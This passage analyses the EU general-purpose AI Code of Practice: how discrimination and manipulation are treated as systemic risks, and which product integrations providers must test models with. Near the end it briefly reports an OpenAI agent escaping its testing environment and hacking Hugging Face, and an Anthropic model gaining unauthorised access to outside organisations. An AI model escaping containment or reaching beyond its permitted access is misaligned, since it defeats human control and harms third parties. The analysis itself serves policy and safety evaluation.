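A week after the third draft came out, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark on Fundamental Rights* (2025) that the drafters had read the Act too narrowly by demanding a direct causal link between a risk and a model's most advanced abilities. CDT thought that how widely people use a model should count too, because a very widely used model can spread an old problem much further.

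CDT also argued that discrimination has something to do with advanced abilities, citing a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues of language models' prejudice against speakers of African-American English. Larger models processed the dialect better but could also show more prejudice against its speakers. The study is good evidence that a bias can survive or even grow as models improve, but weaker evidence that the bias is "specific to" the most advanced models, because smaller models had it too.

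If that legal phrase covers any risk that grows with a model's abilities, the dialect finding suggests that some kinds of discrimination could qualify. If it covers only risks that are absent from lesser models, manipulation may not qualify either, since a fairly simple chatbot can deceive people. The capability test alone therefore does not clearly explain why the drafters treated the two risks differently.

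CDT's other main argument was that the laws named by the drafters leave gaps:

- A product built on a model may fall outside the Act's high-risk rules altogether.
- Even for a high-risk system, the duty to manage risks covers only those that the system's design, or adequate technical information, can reasonably reduce.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
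- The Digital Markets Act contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

The second gap is real but smaller than CDT suggested. The maker of a hiring tool can remove names from applications before the model reads them, and can have a person review rejections. Removing an applicant's dialect from a cover letter is harder. The maker may need the model provider's help with that, but the third draft did not require providers to tell customers how they had looked for bias in their training data.

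When a risk was moved to the optional list, providers no longer had to define in advance what level of it would be unacceptable, as they did for compulsory risks. External assessors would examine it only if the provider had selected it. A provider that left out discrimination would therefore have no self-imposed limit on that risk, and no external assessor would review the decision to omit it.

Eight people who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, its lead negotiator in the European Parliament, also protested. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen, they wrote that making the assessment of these risks voluntary "was never the intention". They accused the drafters of confusing which models fall under the stricter rules with which risks providers must assess. Advanced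 capabilities help decide which models are covered, but the provider of a covered model must assess every systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights.

The wording of the Act does not fully support them, because the link to high-impact capabilities comes from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), not from the Code's drafters. But Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that models may pose, which is hard to reconcile with the view that discrimination can never be a systemic risk.

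The chairs of the safety chapter partly replied in a July 2025 statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the final text. They called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk, and urged the Commission to make clear that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to those capabilities. They mainly wanted to limit how many companies the rules covered, and they did not mention discrimination or respond to CDT's evidence on dialect. The European Commission defines systemic risk in similar terms in its Q&A on the Code, last updated in July 2026.

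### Why a worst-case test does not work for discrimination

A technical argument for treating the risks differently is better than the argument from direct knowledge. With hacking, as in the earlier example of the agent, testing one strongly equipped system can often show the most that weaker ones could do. The same applies to helping someone build a weapon.

Discrimination is a gap between groups of people. In a hiring system, it is the difference between the share of qualified applicants from one group whom the system invites to interview and the share of equally qualified applicants from another. Adding a new tool to the system can change both shares, so the gap may grow or shrink, and the best-equipped system need not have the largest gap.

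Suppose that a model scores CVs, and that 1,000 equally qualified people apply from each of two groups. Without any bias, the scores of both groups would be spread evenly between 50 and 80. The model gives everyone in the second group three points too few, perhaps because of how they write. The effect depends on where the employer sets the pass mark:

| Employer's setup | Points lost by the second group | Invited from the first group | Invited from the second group |
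|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 56 | 3 | 800 | 700 |
| Pass mark of 74 | 3 | 200 | 100 |
| Pass mark of 74, and the model can also see work samples | 1 | 200 | 167 |
| Pass mark of 74, and the model can also see home addresses | 5 | 200 | 33 |

With a pass mark of 74, the employer invites 20 percent of the first group. People in the second group must deserve at least 77 to score 74, and only 10 percent do, so they are half as likely to be invited. With a pass mark of 56, the same bias reduces their invitations by only an eighth. The last two rows are based on the assumptions that work samples make the model give more weight to relevant skills and that addresses increase its bias. Both systems have more information than the original tool, but the one with work samples is fairer and the one with addresses is much less fair.

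Suppose another company builds a writing aid on the same model. The same prejudice may lead it to "correct" a user's dialect more often than necessary. This could annoy people, and across millions of users it might discourage use of the dialect. But users can reject each suggestion, and nobody loses a job interview because of it. A test that measures how the prejudice affects CV scores would not show how serious the problem is in this product.

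A tester could produce the largest possible gap by instructing the model to reject everyone in the second group. This would show only that the model follows instructions, since a spreadsheet given the same rule would produce the same gap. The second draft sensibly excluded intentional misuse from this category, which left the provider to look for unfairness that arises without such an instruction.

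Tests of the model itself can still reveal a bias that the provider should correct or tell its customers about. A provider can give the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the name or the style of writing, and compare the scores. Hofmann and colleagues found dialect prejudice by testing models directly, without a finished hiring product, and CDT Europe's submission cites an audit of race and gender bias in hiring that tested a GPT model. 5Rights Foundation and its co-signatories also pointed to a list of hazards that MLCommons, an engineering consortium, had drawn up for general-purpose models. Tests of the model cannot show that every product will be fair, because a model that scores CVs evenly may still treat loan applicants unevenly.

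Discrimination therefore only partly meets the second draft's criterion. The provider can assess the model's tendencies in a few foreseeable uses, while the employer has to check the results for its own applicants. This is a good reason to divide the work between them, but a much weaker reason to make the provider's share optional.

### Where manipulation fits

Microsoft made nearly the same argument about manipulation that providers had made about discrimination. It wrote in its *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* that manipulation depends on context and on how the system is deployed. It associated manipulative behaviour with features that companies add when turning a model into a product. It wanted the drafters to move the risk to an appendix that providers need only consider.

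The third draft's definition gave this argument some support. Under its guidance, the risk existed if a provider could not rule out, beyond reasonable doubt, that its model would enable manipulative or deceptive techniques "when integrated into an AI system". The drafters thus defined a risk of the model by what a product might do with it. They did the same, in effect, for hacking, since a model without tools cannot break into a network. However, a risk that appears only in a product may still come mainly from the model's abilities.

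Hugging Face objected on different grounds. In March 2025 it saw no convincing evidence that better models played a major part in misinformation on online platforms. It also feared that developers would define "harmful" and "manipulation" themselves, although their commercial interests might conflict with public health. These terms would be hard to define whatever the evidence on newer models, because, as CDT Europe pointed out, every election campaign and advertisement tries to persuade people.

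A provider can test for deliberate manipulation much as it tests for hacking. It can remove the model's safeguards, give the model personal information about volunteers, let it talk to them at length, and measure how far their opinions move. If this system fails to persuade anyone, a less capable one built on the same model probably will too. This upper limit is less reliable than the one for hacking, because volunteers may be more suspicious than ordinary users and because people are easier to persuade on some subjects than on others.

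Even a good test of persuasion measures only the effect on each person, while the total harm also depends on how many people the product reaches. Suppose the strongest system changes the minds of 2 people in 100 but reaches only 50,000, and so persuades 1,000. A weaker system that changes the minds of 1 in 500 but reaches 10 million would persuade 20,000. The provider can account for this by combining the result of its strongest test with an estimate of the largest likely audience. For that, it needs to know roughly how popular products might become, which is easier than foreseeing each product.

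Unintended manipulation is closer to discrimination. A company might adjust a companion app to keep people talking, and the app might learn to make lonely users feel guilty about leaving. A test in which the model argues about politics would reveal little about this behaviour. Whether it appears depends on what the company rewards and who uses the app, so the provider would have to test something like a companion app to find the problem.

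The final definition fits the first kind of manipulation better. Samwald and colleagues describe the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers, and they dropped the third draft's reference to integration into a system. This kind of manipulation belongs on a list of risks that providers must test for. Microsoft's argument is stronger for the companion app, but even there it is at least as good a reason to test a realistic product as to skip testing.

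### What the final Code kept

In the final Code, Samwald and colleagues kept the third draft's four compulsory risks, including harmful manipulation, and called them "specified" risks. Every Signatory must treat these as systemic. Under Measure 2.1, each Signatory must also list other risks that its model might pose, based on five broad types of risk. These types match those in the Act's definition of systemic risk and include risks to fundamental rights.

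Signatories must draw on a set of examples, including non-discrimination, when they compile this list. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic. The sources still include discriminatory bias, and the final Code adds abilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". Under the third draft, a provider had to select a further risk only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose it, and it consulted the examples "as appropriate". The final process makes it harder for a provider to leave out discrimination without considering it.

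Gilbert + Tobin describe the result as an attempt to "split the difference". The compromise still favours the narrower reading, because one essential characteristic of a systemic risk is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer of the model in the CV example would have to put discrimination on its first list and look at the evidence of bias. It could then conclude that weaker models have the same bias and end its analysis. If it instead found the risk to be systemic, it would have to analyse discrimination as fully as the four specified risks and again consider products such as hiring tools.

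## What the final Code requires, with a worked example

The final Code has no separate provision on models as parts of systems. Samwald and colleagues split the subject between a recital, which keeps the broad standard of reasonable foreseeability, and an appendix on elicitation, which sets a narrower rule for testing. When assessing risk, a provider should consider any kind of product it can reasonably foresee. But it only has to test its model under conditions like those in products it plans, considers or knows about, and with methods available to likely attackers.

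### The recital and the testing rule

Recital (b) keeps the third draft's standard that providers should consider, "as reasonably foreseeable", the architecture, software and computing power that may accompany the model in a product. This standard applies to the whole process of managing risk, including working out how harm could come about, testing the model and choosing safeguards.

Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum requirements for elicitation in model testing. Testers must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the provider's risk scenarios. They must also match the model's "expected use context", for example by giving it equivalent scaffolding or tools. That context depends partly on integrations "planned or considered for the model". It also depends on integrations currently used with similar models, if the Signatory knows of them and cannot exclude a similar use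 of its own model.

These integrations only inform the context, so a provider does not have to test each one separately. If three planned products together give the model a web browser, a code editor and a database, one set of tests with all three tools could cover all three products. This addresses much of industry's complaint about the number of possible products.

The glossary also weakens the old objection that such tests concern systems and not models. It defines "model" to include versions with access to different tools, so a provider that tests its model with a customer's likely tools is still testing a model, at least in the Code's terms. The definition probably does not cover a complete product, including its interface and the employee who checks the output.

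### How much weight the recital carries

Recital (b) is weaker than Appendix 3.2 because signatories only "recognise" what is in the recitals, whereas they "commit" to the Commitments and state that they "will" carry out the Measures. An official therefore can't show that a company has broken the Code by citing recital (b) alone, and must identify a Commitment or Measure that the company failed to carry out.

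EU courts use the recitals of a law to interpret unclear provisions but do not let them override clear ones. If the AI Office reads the Code in the same way, recital (b) cannot remove the condition that a provider must know of an integration with a similar model, because Appendix 3.2 states it explicitly, but the recital can help where the Appendix is unclear. Recital (i) supports this use because Signatories accept there that the Commitments and Measures should be interpreted in light of their purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

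The two requirements in Appendix 3.2 are also only a minimum within a more general duty to use state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of underestimating the model. The rule on expected use does not cover a new kind of product that a provider can foresee but nobody has built or planned. An official could still cite recital (b) to argue that state-of-the-art tests would have included the product's tools. A company could reasonably reply that the drafters wrote a specific rule on integrations, and it would be odd if a general phrase in the same Appendix made that rule's conditions pointless.

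The recital has more effect on the steps before testing. Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each systemic risk, and Measure 3.3 requires the provider to build on them when it works out how the harm could happen. The final text omits the third draft's explicit requirement that scenarios reflect reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses. But because of recital (b), a provider would still find it hard to defend leaving out an obvious kind of product. The scenarios then determine which attackers the testers have to match.

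### "Planned or considered"

This phrase clearly covers a provider's own products. "Considered" is broader than "planned" and includes a product that the company is weighing but has not approved. It is unclear whether it also includes a product that an engineer suggests once in a meeting and nobody mentions again. If every such idea counted, companies would have a reason to stop writing ideas down.

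The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had already dealt with a similar problem when it dropped a requirement that reports to the AI Office match the ones a company uses for its internal decisions. One concern was that legal departments might start to require strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. A sensible reading of "considered" would cover ideas a company has done real work on and leave out passing suggestions.

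Appendix 3.2 also does not specify whose plans count. If only the Signatory's did, a customer's product would fall outside the phrase even if the customer had described it to the provider in detail. It is more convincing to include other actors' plans, because the glossary defines use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors". But the phrase cannot cover everyone's plans, since a provider could not know about them all. The drafters probably had in mind plans that a provider would know about anyway, which would explain why they did not explicitly require that the provider know about them.

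Read literally, the Appendix also omits products that already run on the model itself, because they are no longer planned and do not use a "similar" model. The drafters were probably thinking of tests before release. When a provider repeats its tests later, it would make no sense to ignore the products people have built, and the purposive reading in recital (i) is enough to include them.

### "Known"

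The knowledge condition is the largest concession to providers. This part of Appendix 3.2 depends on what the Signatory actually knows, whereas the third draft depended on what a careful provider ought to expect. A provider does not break this rule by failing to test for a product it has never heard of, even if all its competitors know about it.

Companies may also dispute whose knowledge counts as the Signatory's. A salesperson may know that a customer has connected the model to the controls of a power station, while the testers do not. The Code does not define the Signatory's knowledge, but Measure 8.2 makes it harder for such facts to stay with the sales staff, because management must oversee the allocation of resources, including "access to information and knowledge", to the people responsible for systemic risk.

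### "Similar models"

The glossary defines a similar model as one that the Signatory can assume, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. The second draft required a much closer match, enough to convince most AI safety researchers that the risks were nearly the same. That draft let providers test less if they had results from similar models, whereas in Appendix 3.2 a similar model is a reason to test more, so a looser definition is more cautious.

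The word "affordances" could still cause disputes. It refers to features of a model's set-up that influence what the model can do, and Appendix 1.3.3 lists access to tools and physical systems as an example. A provider could argue that a rival's model that runs laboratory equipment is not similar to its own model, which has no such equipment. This would be circular, because the test is meant to show what the provider's model could do if someone connected it to that equipment.

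A more serious difficulty is that there may be no model similar to the most advanced one. Read literally, the rule would let a provider whose model is far ahead of all others ignore the products built on weaker ones. But many customers will switch their existing products to the new model, and a provider that expects this has arguably "considered" those integrations. Otherwise the rule would require less of providers with the most advanced models, which are the drafters' main concern.

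A Signatory need not bring in independent evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* objects that even models with similar architectures can pose different systemic risks depending on how, where and by whom they are used. The exemption partly meets this objection because it applies only if the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario and does not know of a difference in affordances that would foreseeably make the risk materially greater. Foreseeability therefore remains in the operative text as a condition for skipping independent evaluation.

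### "Cannot exclude a similar use"

This condition is strict once a provider knows of an integration with a similar model, because a use can be unlikely and still be impossible to exclude. The third draft would have let a provider leave out a use that it could not reasonably foresee for its own model, even if it had read about the same use with another model. The final rule may therefore cover more known integrations than the third draft did, though the Code's principle of proportionality presumably keeps out the most remote possibilities.

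Forbidding a use in the terms of service would probably not be enough to exclude it. Measure 3.5 lists collecting information on breaches of such terms as a method of monitoring, so the drafters expected some customers to ignore them. A technical reason is better. For instance, a model that cannot process images cannot directly run a product that depends on a camera. A provider that hosts its model can also check who its customers are and block certain connections. Once a provider has published the weights, it has few grounds left for excluding a use.

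### Whether a provider can avoid the duty by not looking

The knowledge condition discourages providers from looking for risky products built on their rivals' models, because a company that searches carefully may have more to test than one that never looks. Several other measures reduce the advantage of not looking, but none removes it.

Under Measure 3.1, a Signatory must gather model-independent information about each systemic risk. The suggested methods include web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases and expert interviews. Under Measure 3.2, it must use this information to design its tests. A provider that studies biological risks in this way is likely to come across a published tool that lets a model control laboratory equipment, and it then knows that such an integration exists.

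But providers choose their own methods, and the search need only be as broad and deep as appropriate for the risk. The Code's example of a market analysis covers the capabilities of other models, not the products built on them. No measure requires a provider to survey those products.

The duty to monitor models after release has a similar weakness. Measure 3.5 requires a Signatory to gather information about its model's affordances and effects, and to monitor the model in its own products. For other firms' products, the Signatory must "take into account" the Measure's example methods, such as watching software repositories. The drafters dropped the third draft's fallback duty to seek missing information from customers and users. Signatories must tell downstream firms how to report serious incidents, but other cooperation with those firms is now mostly left to recital (e), which ALLAI welcomed.

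Providers also learn about downstream products without searching for them. Under the Code's transparency chapter, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, downstream providers can ask for further information they need to integrate a model, and signatories must normally reply within 14 days. A customer that asks how well a model can operate a certain machine has told the provider about its plans. Annex XI of the AI Act also requires providers to document the type and nature of the AI systems into which others can integrate their model, so a provider that has done this cannot easily claim that it never considered any such systems.

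The duty to explain is probably a better safeguard than the duty to search. In its Model Report, a Signatory must describe how it expects people to use the model (Measure 7.1). It must also explain its "uncertainties and assumptions" about how others would use the model and integrate it into AI systems, and describe how its testers elicited the model's abilities (Measure 7.3). If a provider assumed that nobody would connect its model to laboratory equipment, an official could disprove the assumption with a short web search. The AI Office can also compare reports. If one company discusses a laboratory tool and its closest competitor mentions none, the Office can ask the competitor why.

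This safeguard depends on how much detail the AI Office demands. The third draft required an explanation for each evaluation, while the final text allows a general one. As in the third draft, a provider does not have to list the integrations it rejected. Under Measure 10.1, the AI Office can ask for the key decisions in a risk assessment, which should include a decision to search narrowly. It can also ask how the model fits into AI systems, but the Signatory has to describe only what it knows about this, so here too a Signatory that knows less has less to hand over.

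The requirement to match likely attackers is the hardest to avoid because it applies whether or not the provider knows about any product. It works well for hacking but poorly for accidents. The final Code's definition of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks covers "attacks or accidents", whereas the second draft mentioned only attacks. If a careful scientist's laboratory tool makes a dangerous mistake, there is no attacker for the testers to match. Providers therefore avoid the most work by not looking for legitimate products that few outsiders know about and that could cause harm by accident.

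### Four integrations under the four texts

Suppose a company offers a model in two ways. Customers can send requests to it over the internet through an API (an interface that lets one program use another), and anyone can download the weights. Four products are relevant:

- The company's own coding assistant writes and runs software.
- A customer's security-testing agent looks for flaws in its clients' networks, with their permission. The customer has discussed the agent with the provider.
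- A laboratory-control tool plans experiments and operates robots. It runs on a rival's similar model, and its developer has published a full description.
- A hobbyist's agent runs an online shop from a home computer, with access to email and a payment account. The hobbyist downloaded the weights, and the provider has never heard of the project.

In this example, each product is relevant to one of the risks the provider must assess. The table shows what each text would have required.

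| Integration | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own coding assistant | Provider tests a representative system | Provider tests it | Provider tests with its context of use in mind | Provider tests with equivalent tools and scaffolding |
| Customer's security-testing agent | Provider tests a representative system, if it "intends" this use | Unclear: no specific duty for either company, but the elicitation rule probably requires a similar test by the provider | Provider takes it into account | Provider tests with equivalent tools; slightly unclear, because "considered" may not include customers' plans |
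| Laboratory-control tool | Unclear: foreseeable, but perhaps not intended | Unclear: no specific duty, and the elicitation rule covers only misuse clearly | Provider takes it into account, if a careful provider would expect such a use | Provider tests with equivalent tools if it knows of the tool; otherwise unclear |
| Hobbyist's agent | Unclear: the worst-case test may show similar abilities | Unclear: no specific duty, though the elicitation rule may cover similar misuse | Unclear: this agent is not foreseeable, but its general kind probably is | No duty for this agent; provider tests for its general kind if it knows of similar agents |

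Under all four texts, the provider must do any required testing in this example. The customer would have had to test its security agent only under the second draft's licence clause, which would also have required the hobbyist to test the shop agent. The clause applied only if the provider had no products of its own, and this provider has a coding assistant. That assistant has nothing to do with either agent, so the clause divided the work arbitrarily.

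The coding assistant is the easy case because the provider knows which tools the assistant has and can test the model with the same ones.

Two parts of the final rule lead to tests for the security agent. The customer's plans probably make it an integration "considered for the model". Criminals could also build something similar from the public weights, so the provider has to match their abilities in its tests in any case. A test with an attacker's tools shows whether the model can break into a network, while a test in the customer's setting can also show whether an agent with honest instructions stays within the network it has permission to examine.

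The laboratory tool shows most clearly the effect of changing the test from foreseeability to knowledge. Under the third draft, the tool's published description would have been strong evidence that a careful provider should expect such a use. Under the final Code, this part of Appendix 3.2 applies only if the provider knows about the tool. The other conditions are easily met, because the rival's model is similar and the provider cannot stop people from connecting downloaded copies to robots. A provider that missed the tool because it searched the literature badly has not broken this part of the appendix, though it may have broken Measure 3.1.

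A provider that does know about the tool can test its model without the rival's model or a real laboratory. It can write a simulation that accepts the same commands as the robots, and give the model a harmless procedure that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. The testers then check whether the model completes the procedure and detects when a step goes wrong. They can compare this with how well the model describes the procedure in text. If it does much better with the simulated robots, tests of text alone would have underestimated the risk. Measure 3.2 lists simulations among its examples of evaluation methods.

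If the provider offered only the API, it might be able to leave out this test, because it could vet customers who work in biology and block the software that controls the robots. It is unclear whether this would be enough to "exclude" the use, since a customer could pass the model's instructions to the robots through another program.

No text requires a provider to find one unknown person's agent before releasing its model. "Integration" in Appendix 3.2 could mean a particular product or a kind of product, and the second meaning fits better because the rule is about equivalent tools and scaffolding. If the provider knows that people run unattended agents with email and payment accounts on similar models, it should test its own model with such access. Those tests would cover the hobbyist's shop even if the provider doesn't know it exists. If the hobbyist has added something unusual, such as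 control of a neighbour's heating system, the tests probably won't cover it.

The provider's obligations could change after release if the hobbyist publishes the code and thousands of people copy it. A provider that monitors software repositories would probably notice. Measure 7.6 gives a material change in a model's integrations as an example of a reason to update the Model Report, if the change seriously weakens the argument that the risks are acceptable. The provider must then repeat the full risk assessment, although it can reuse the parts that are still appropriate. It must finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the reason, so this period may start much later for a provider that does not monitor repositories.

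### What the drafters narrowed and what they kept

The final Code keeps the first draft's basic design but replaces the representative and worst-case test systems with the expected use context and the abilities of likely attackers. The provider is still responsible for the tests, whether it sells access to the model or publishes the weights.

For ordinary products, the drafters replaced most of the foreseeability standard with a narrower one based on plans and knowledge. They also lowered the worst case from the model's maximum potential to what relevant attackers can do. This second change may make little difference in practice, because the glossary describes elicitation as measuring the full range of abilities "that can likely be attained", and the Model Report must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the "fully elicited" model.

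The final Code also requires less repeat testing than the first draft, which required providers to revisit their assessments at least every six months for every model in use that posed systemic risk. The final Code requires six-monthly updates only for a provider's most capable models, with exceptions, for example if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed.

The final text is firmer than the first draft in a few respects. A provider can no longer argue that a use must be both intended and foreseeable before it counts. It must also consider products built on its rivals' models, which the first draft did not mention. The recital keeps the third draft's firmer wording.

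The chairs have not publicly given a specific reason for these changes. Their July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but does not discuss integrations. One constraint was probably the scope of the Act. The European Commission maintains that the Code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. Given that position, a duty based on what a provider plans or knows is easier to defend than a duty to anticipate products from developers it does not know.

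ALLAI blames the process, complaining that a few open comment rounds were followed by several closed workshops with providers, and that the result relies heavily on existing industry practice. The condition of knowledge fits that account because it removes the uncertainty that providers had complained about most. But Appendix 3.2 requires Signatories to use information about surrounding systems when they design their tests, although Microsoft had wanted that information to be optional.

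## Whether the duty has proved workable

By December 2026, most providers of the most advanced models had signed the Code, and the European Commission had begun to enforce the Act. None of the Commission's publicly reported actions had depended on which integrations a provider should have tested. Experiments and security incidents provide better evidence, which supports testing models with realistic tools, as proposed in the third draft, but also supports the industry's point that some dangers depend on details only the customer knows.

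### How much scaffolding changes a model's results

SWE-bench is a public test of 2,294 real problems from open-source software. The earliest tests gave a model some of the relevant files and asked for a solution in a single reply. In 2024, John Yang and colleagues at Princeton released SWE-agent, scaffolding that lets a model search a project's files, edit them and run the code. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3 percent of the problems in the simpler set-up and 12.5 percent with SWE-agent. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 3.8 to 10.5 percent.

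A provider that had tested GPT-4 Turbo only in the simpler set-up would have missed nearly nine-tenths of what the model could do on this test. Claude 3 Opus was well ahead of GPT-4 Turbo in the simpler set-up but behind it in the other, so the simpler set-up was a poor guide even to which model was more capable.

Both models are long out of date, and the size of the gain may differ in newer ones. But the comparison kept the model and the problems the same and changed only the software around them. It also complicates the shortcut of testing only the strongest configuration, because testers who have tried only one scaffold cannot assume they have found a model's upper limit. Another scaffold may suit the model much better.

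Incidents in 2026 showed that models with tools can break into real computers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes two from that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Neither incident shows how much the tools contributed. But a provider whose own agent has broken into another company's systems can hardly argue that it could not foresee a customer's agent doing the same.

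The OpenAI case also shows that a tester who gives a model strong tools and removes its safeguards must keep the model away from other people's computers. A realistic test of dangerous abilities therefore needs a well-isolated network as well as qualified staff, which is another reason not to expect a small downstream firm to run one.

### What upstream testing could have caught at Binance

In October 2026, attackers stole about 6.3 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. One step of the attack involved one of Binance's internal AI tools.

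The attack took five months, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised programming tool. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned about his work and his colleagues. In September, they contacted a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. They interviewed him over several rounds for a post at a fake company, then sent him a coding test containing malware.

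On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes and moved on to others.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that only the use of the victim's own AI was new in the hack. He lists the other steps, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and says that "None of it required a model".

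Suppose that the tool ran on a general-purpose model from another company. Its provider could have foreseen the kind of attack but not the details:

| | What a provider could foresee | What only Binance could know |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Companies give internal AI tools access to their systems | Which systems this tool could reach |
| Attacker | Criminals take over an employee's computer and use whatever they find on it | Which engineers worked on the wallets, and how well Binance protected their computers |
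| Damage | A hijacked tool can help an attacker move through a company | How an attacker could get from there to the service that signed transfers |

The provider could test for the general problem by simulating a company with an AI assistant and letting a tester take over one employee's account. The tester might then ask the assistant for access to colleagues' computers. If the model usually agreed, the provider could try to train it to question such requests, and could warn customers not to rely on the model to notice an intruder.

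Such a test could not have shown that Binance had given its tool, or its engineers, too much access. A model that refused every suspicious request might not have prevented the theft either, since the attackers already controlled an engineer's computer and might have found another way. Only Binance could check its own permissions, and industry had argued for dividing the work this way.

The case also reveals a weakness in the usual worst-case test, which starts a hacking agent outside a practice network and measures how skilled the model is at breaking in. Binance's attackers were already inside, and the tool's access probably helped them more than any skill at hacking. A model with modest hacking ability can be dangerous if a company gives it access to enough of its systems. To measure the upper limit of this risk, a provider has to test the model with an insider's permissions as well as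 an attacker's tools.

The final Code only partly covers this. Providers know that companies use AI tools internally, so Appendix 3.2 requires them to take such products into account when designing tests. The appendix gives "scaffolding or tools" as its example of what testers should match, but doesn't specify whether they must also match the permissions that usually come with those tools.

A single theft, however large, may not be a systemic risk under the Act. A model weakness that let attackers use thousands of companies' internal tools against them would be much closer to one.

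### Who signed, and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) cited a Commission statement of 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign. They include Microsoft, which had asked the drafters to keep system-level evaluation out of the Code. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* made the company's signature conditional on the AI Board approving the version then under consideration.

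These signatures are evidence against the claim that the final text was unworkable, since the companies were free to refuse. But they show only that the companies considered the Code acceptable, and the European Commission gave them a reason to sign by promising signatories less administrative work and more predictable enforcement. A company might also have signed because it expected the AI Office to interpret a vague rule on integrations leniently.

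Meta said the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Euronews reported. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. His complaint is close to industry's earlier argument about scope, although he did not single out integrations. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules in particular. Its choice suggests it found the duties on testing easier to accept than those on training data.

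Meta still has to comply with Article 55 by other means, so even if it rejects Appendix 3.2, it needs an answer to the question the Appendix addresses.

### What OpenAI has published

Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI wrote in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it had strengthened its approach to safety and security in line with the EU framework. It has also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which builds on its older Preparedness Framework for evaluating and managing serious risks. According to OpenAI's customer guidance, the newer document explains how the company's practices align with legal requirements, including the Code.

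OpenAI's example shows that a large provider can fit the Code into its existing procedures, which counts against the more dramatic warnings about cost. It does not show whose products OpenAI considers. A company that took a narrow view of what it "knows" about its customers could align its procedures with the Code and still test only with the tools in its own chatbot and coding assistant. An outsider would need to see which integrations the company assumed for a particular model and which tools its testers used to judge whether this had happened.

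According to the same guidance, customers and developers are responsible for assessing their own legal obligations. This is correct and consistent with the Code, which does not require customers to test for systemic risk. But it does not help customers decide whether OpenAI's tests cover their products.

### When a customer becomes a provider

Industry worried that a company might take on a provider's duties by adapting someone else's model. The Commission largely addressed this concern in its July 2025 guidelines. As a rule of thumb, a company becomes the provider of a model it has modified only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

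Very few customers will reach this threshold. The model in the earlier example, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, needed about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 1.2 × 10^25. Fine-tuning it on one billion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21 operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold. A customer that only adds tools, instructions or scaffolding does no training.

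The threshold gives small firms certainty, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. A small amount of fine-tuning may stop a model refusing harmful requests, and access to a laboratory or a bank's network can make a model much more dangerous without any further training. In both cases the customer remains a downstream provider, so only the original provider has a duty to assess systemic risk. This makes it more important that its assessment covers such products.

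The start of enforcement did not change this for downstream firms. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for software teams, says that companies building products on Claude or GPT through an API have no new duties as a result. But it advises them to plan for losing a model, since the Commission can restrict or withdraw one. It recommends designing software so that teams can switch models by changing a setting, and at least rehearsing a move to a second supplier.

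### What the AI Office has asked providers

Most supervision happens out of public view. The European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers the first tool of choice, and says it held them throughout the year before its enforcement powers began. It may use those powers where the dialogues are not enough. The AI Office could have questioned a provider's choice of integrations without outsiders hearing of it, so the lack of a public dispute is weak evidence that the rule works smoothly.

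The first formal requests, in late August 2026, went to more than 30 providers, according to Cornelißen, who cites a report that these were mainly companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. But in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission had demanded information from the leading developers. Both accounts could be true if the copyright and safety requests went to different groups.

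In October, Virkkunen listed the subjects of the requests as security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used", according to Constantin's report. Monitoring is the subject closest to the dispute over integrations. A provider that monitors use well will learn what its customers have built, and under Appendix 3.2 that knowledge can increase what it must test. If the AI Office insists on better monitoring, providers will have less to gain from not finding out how their models are used.

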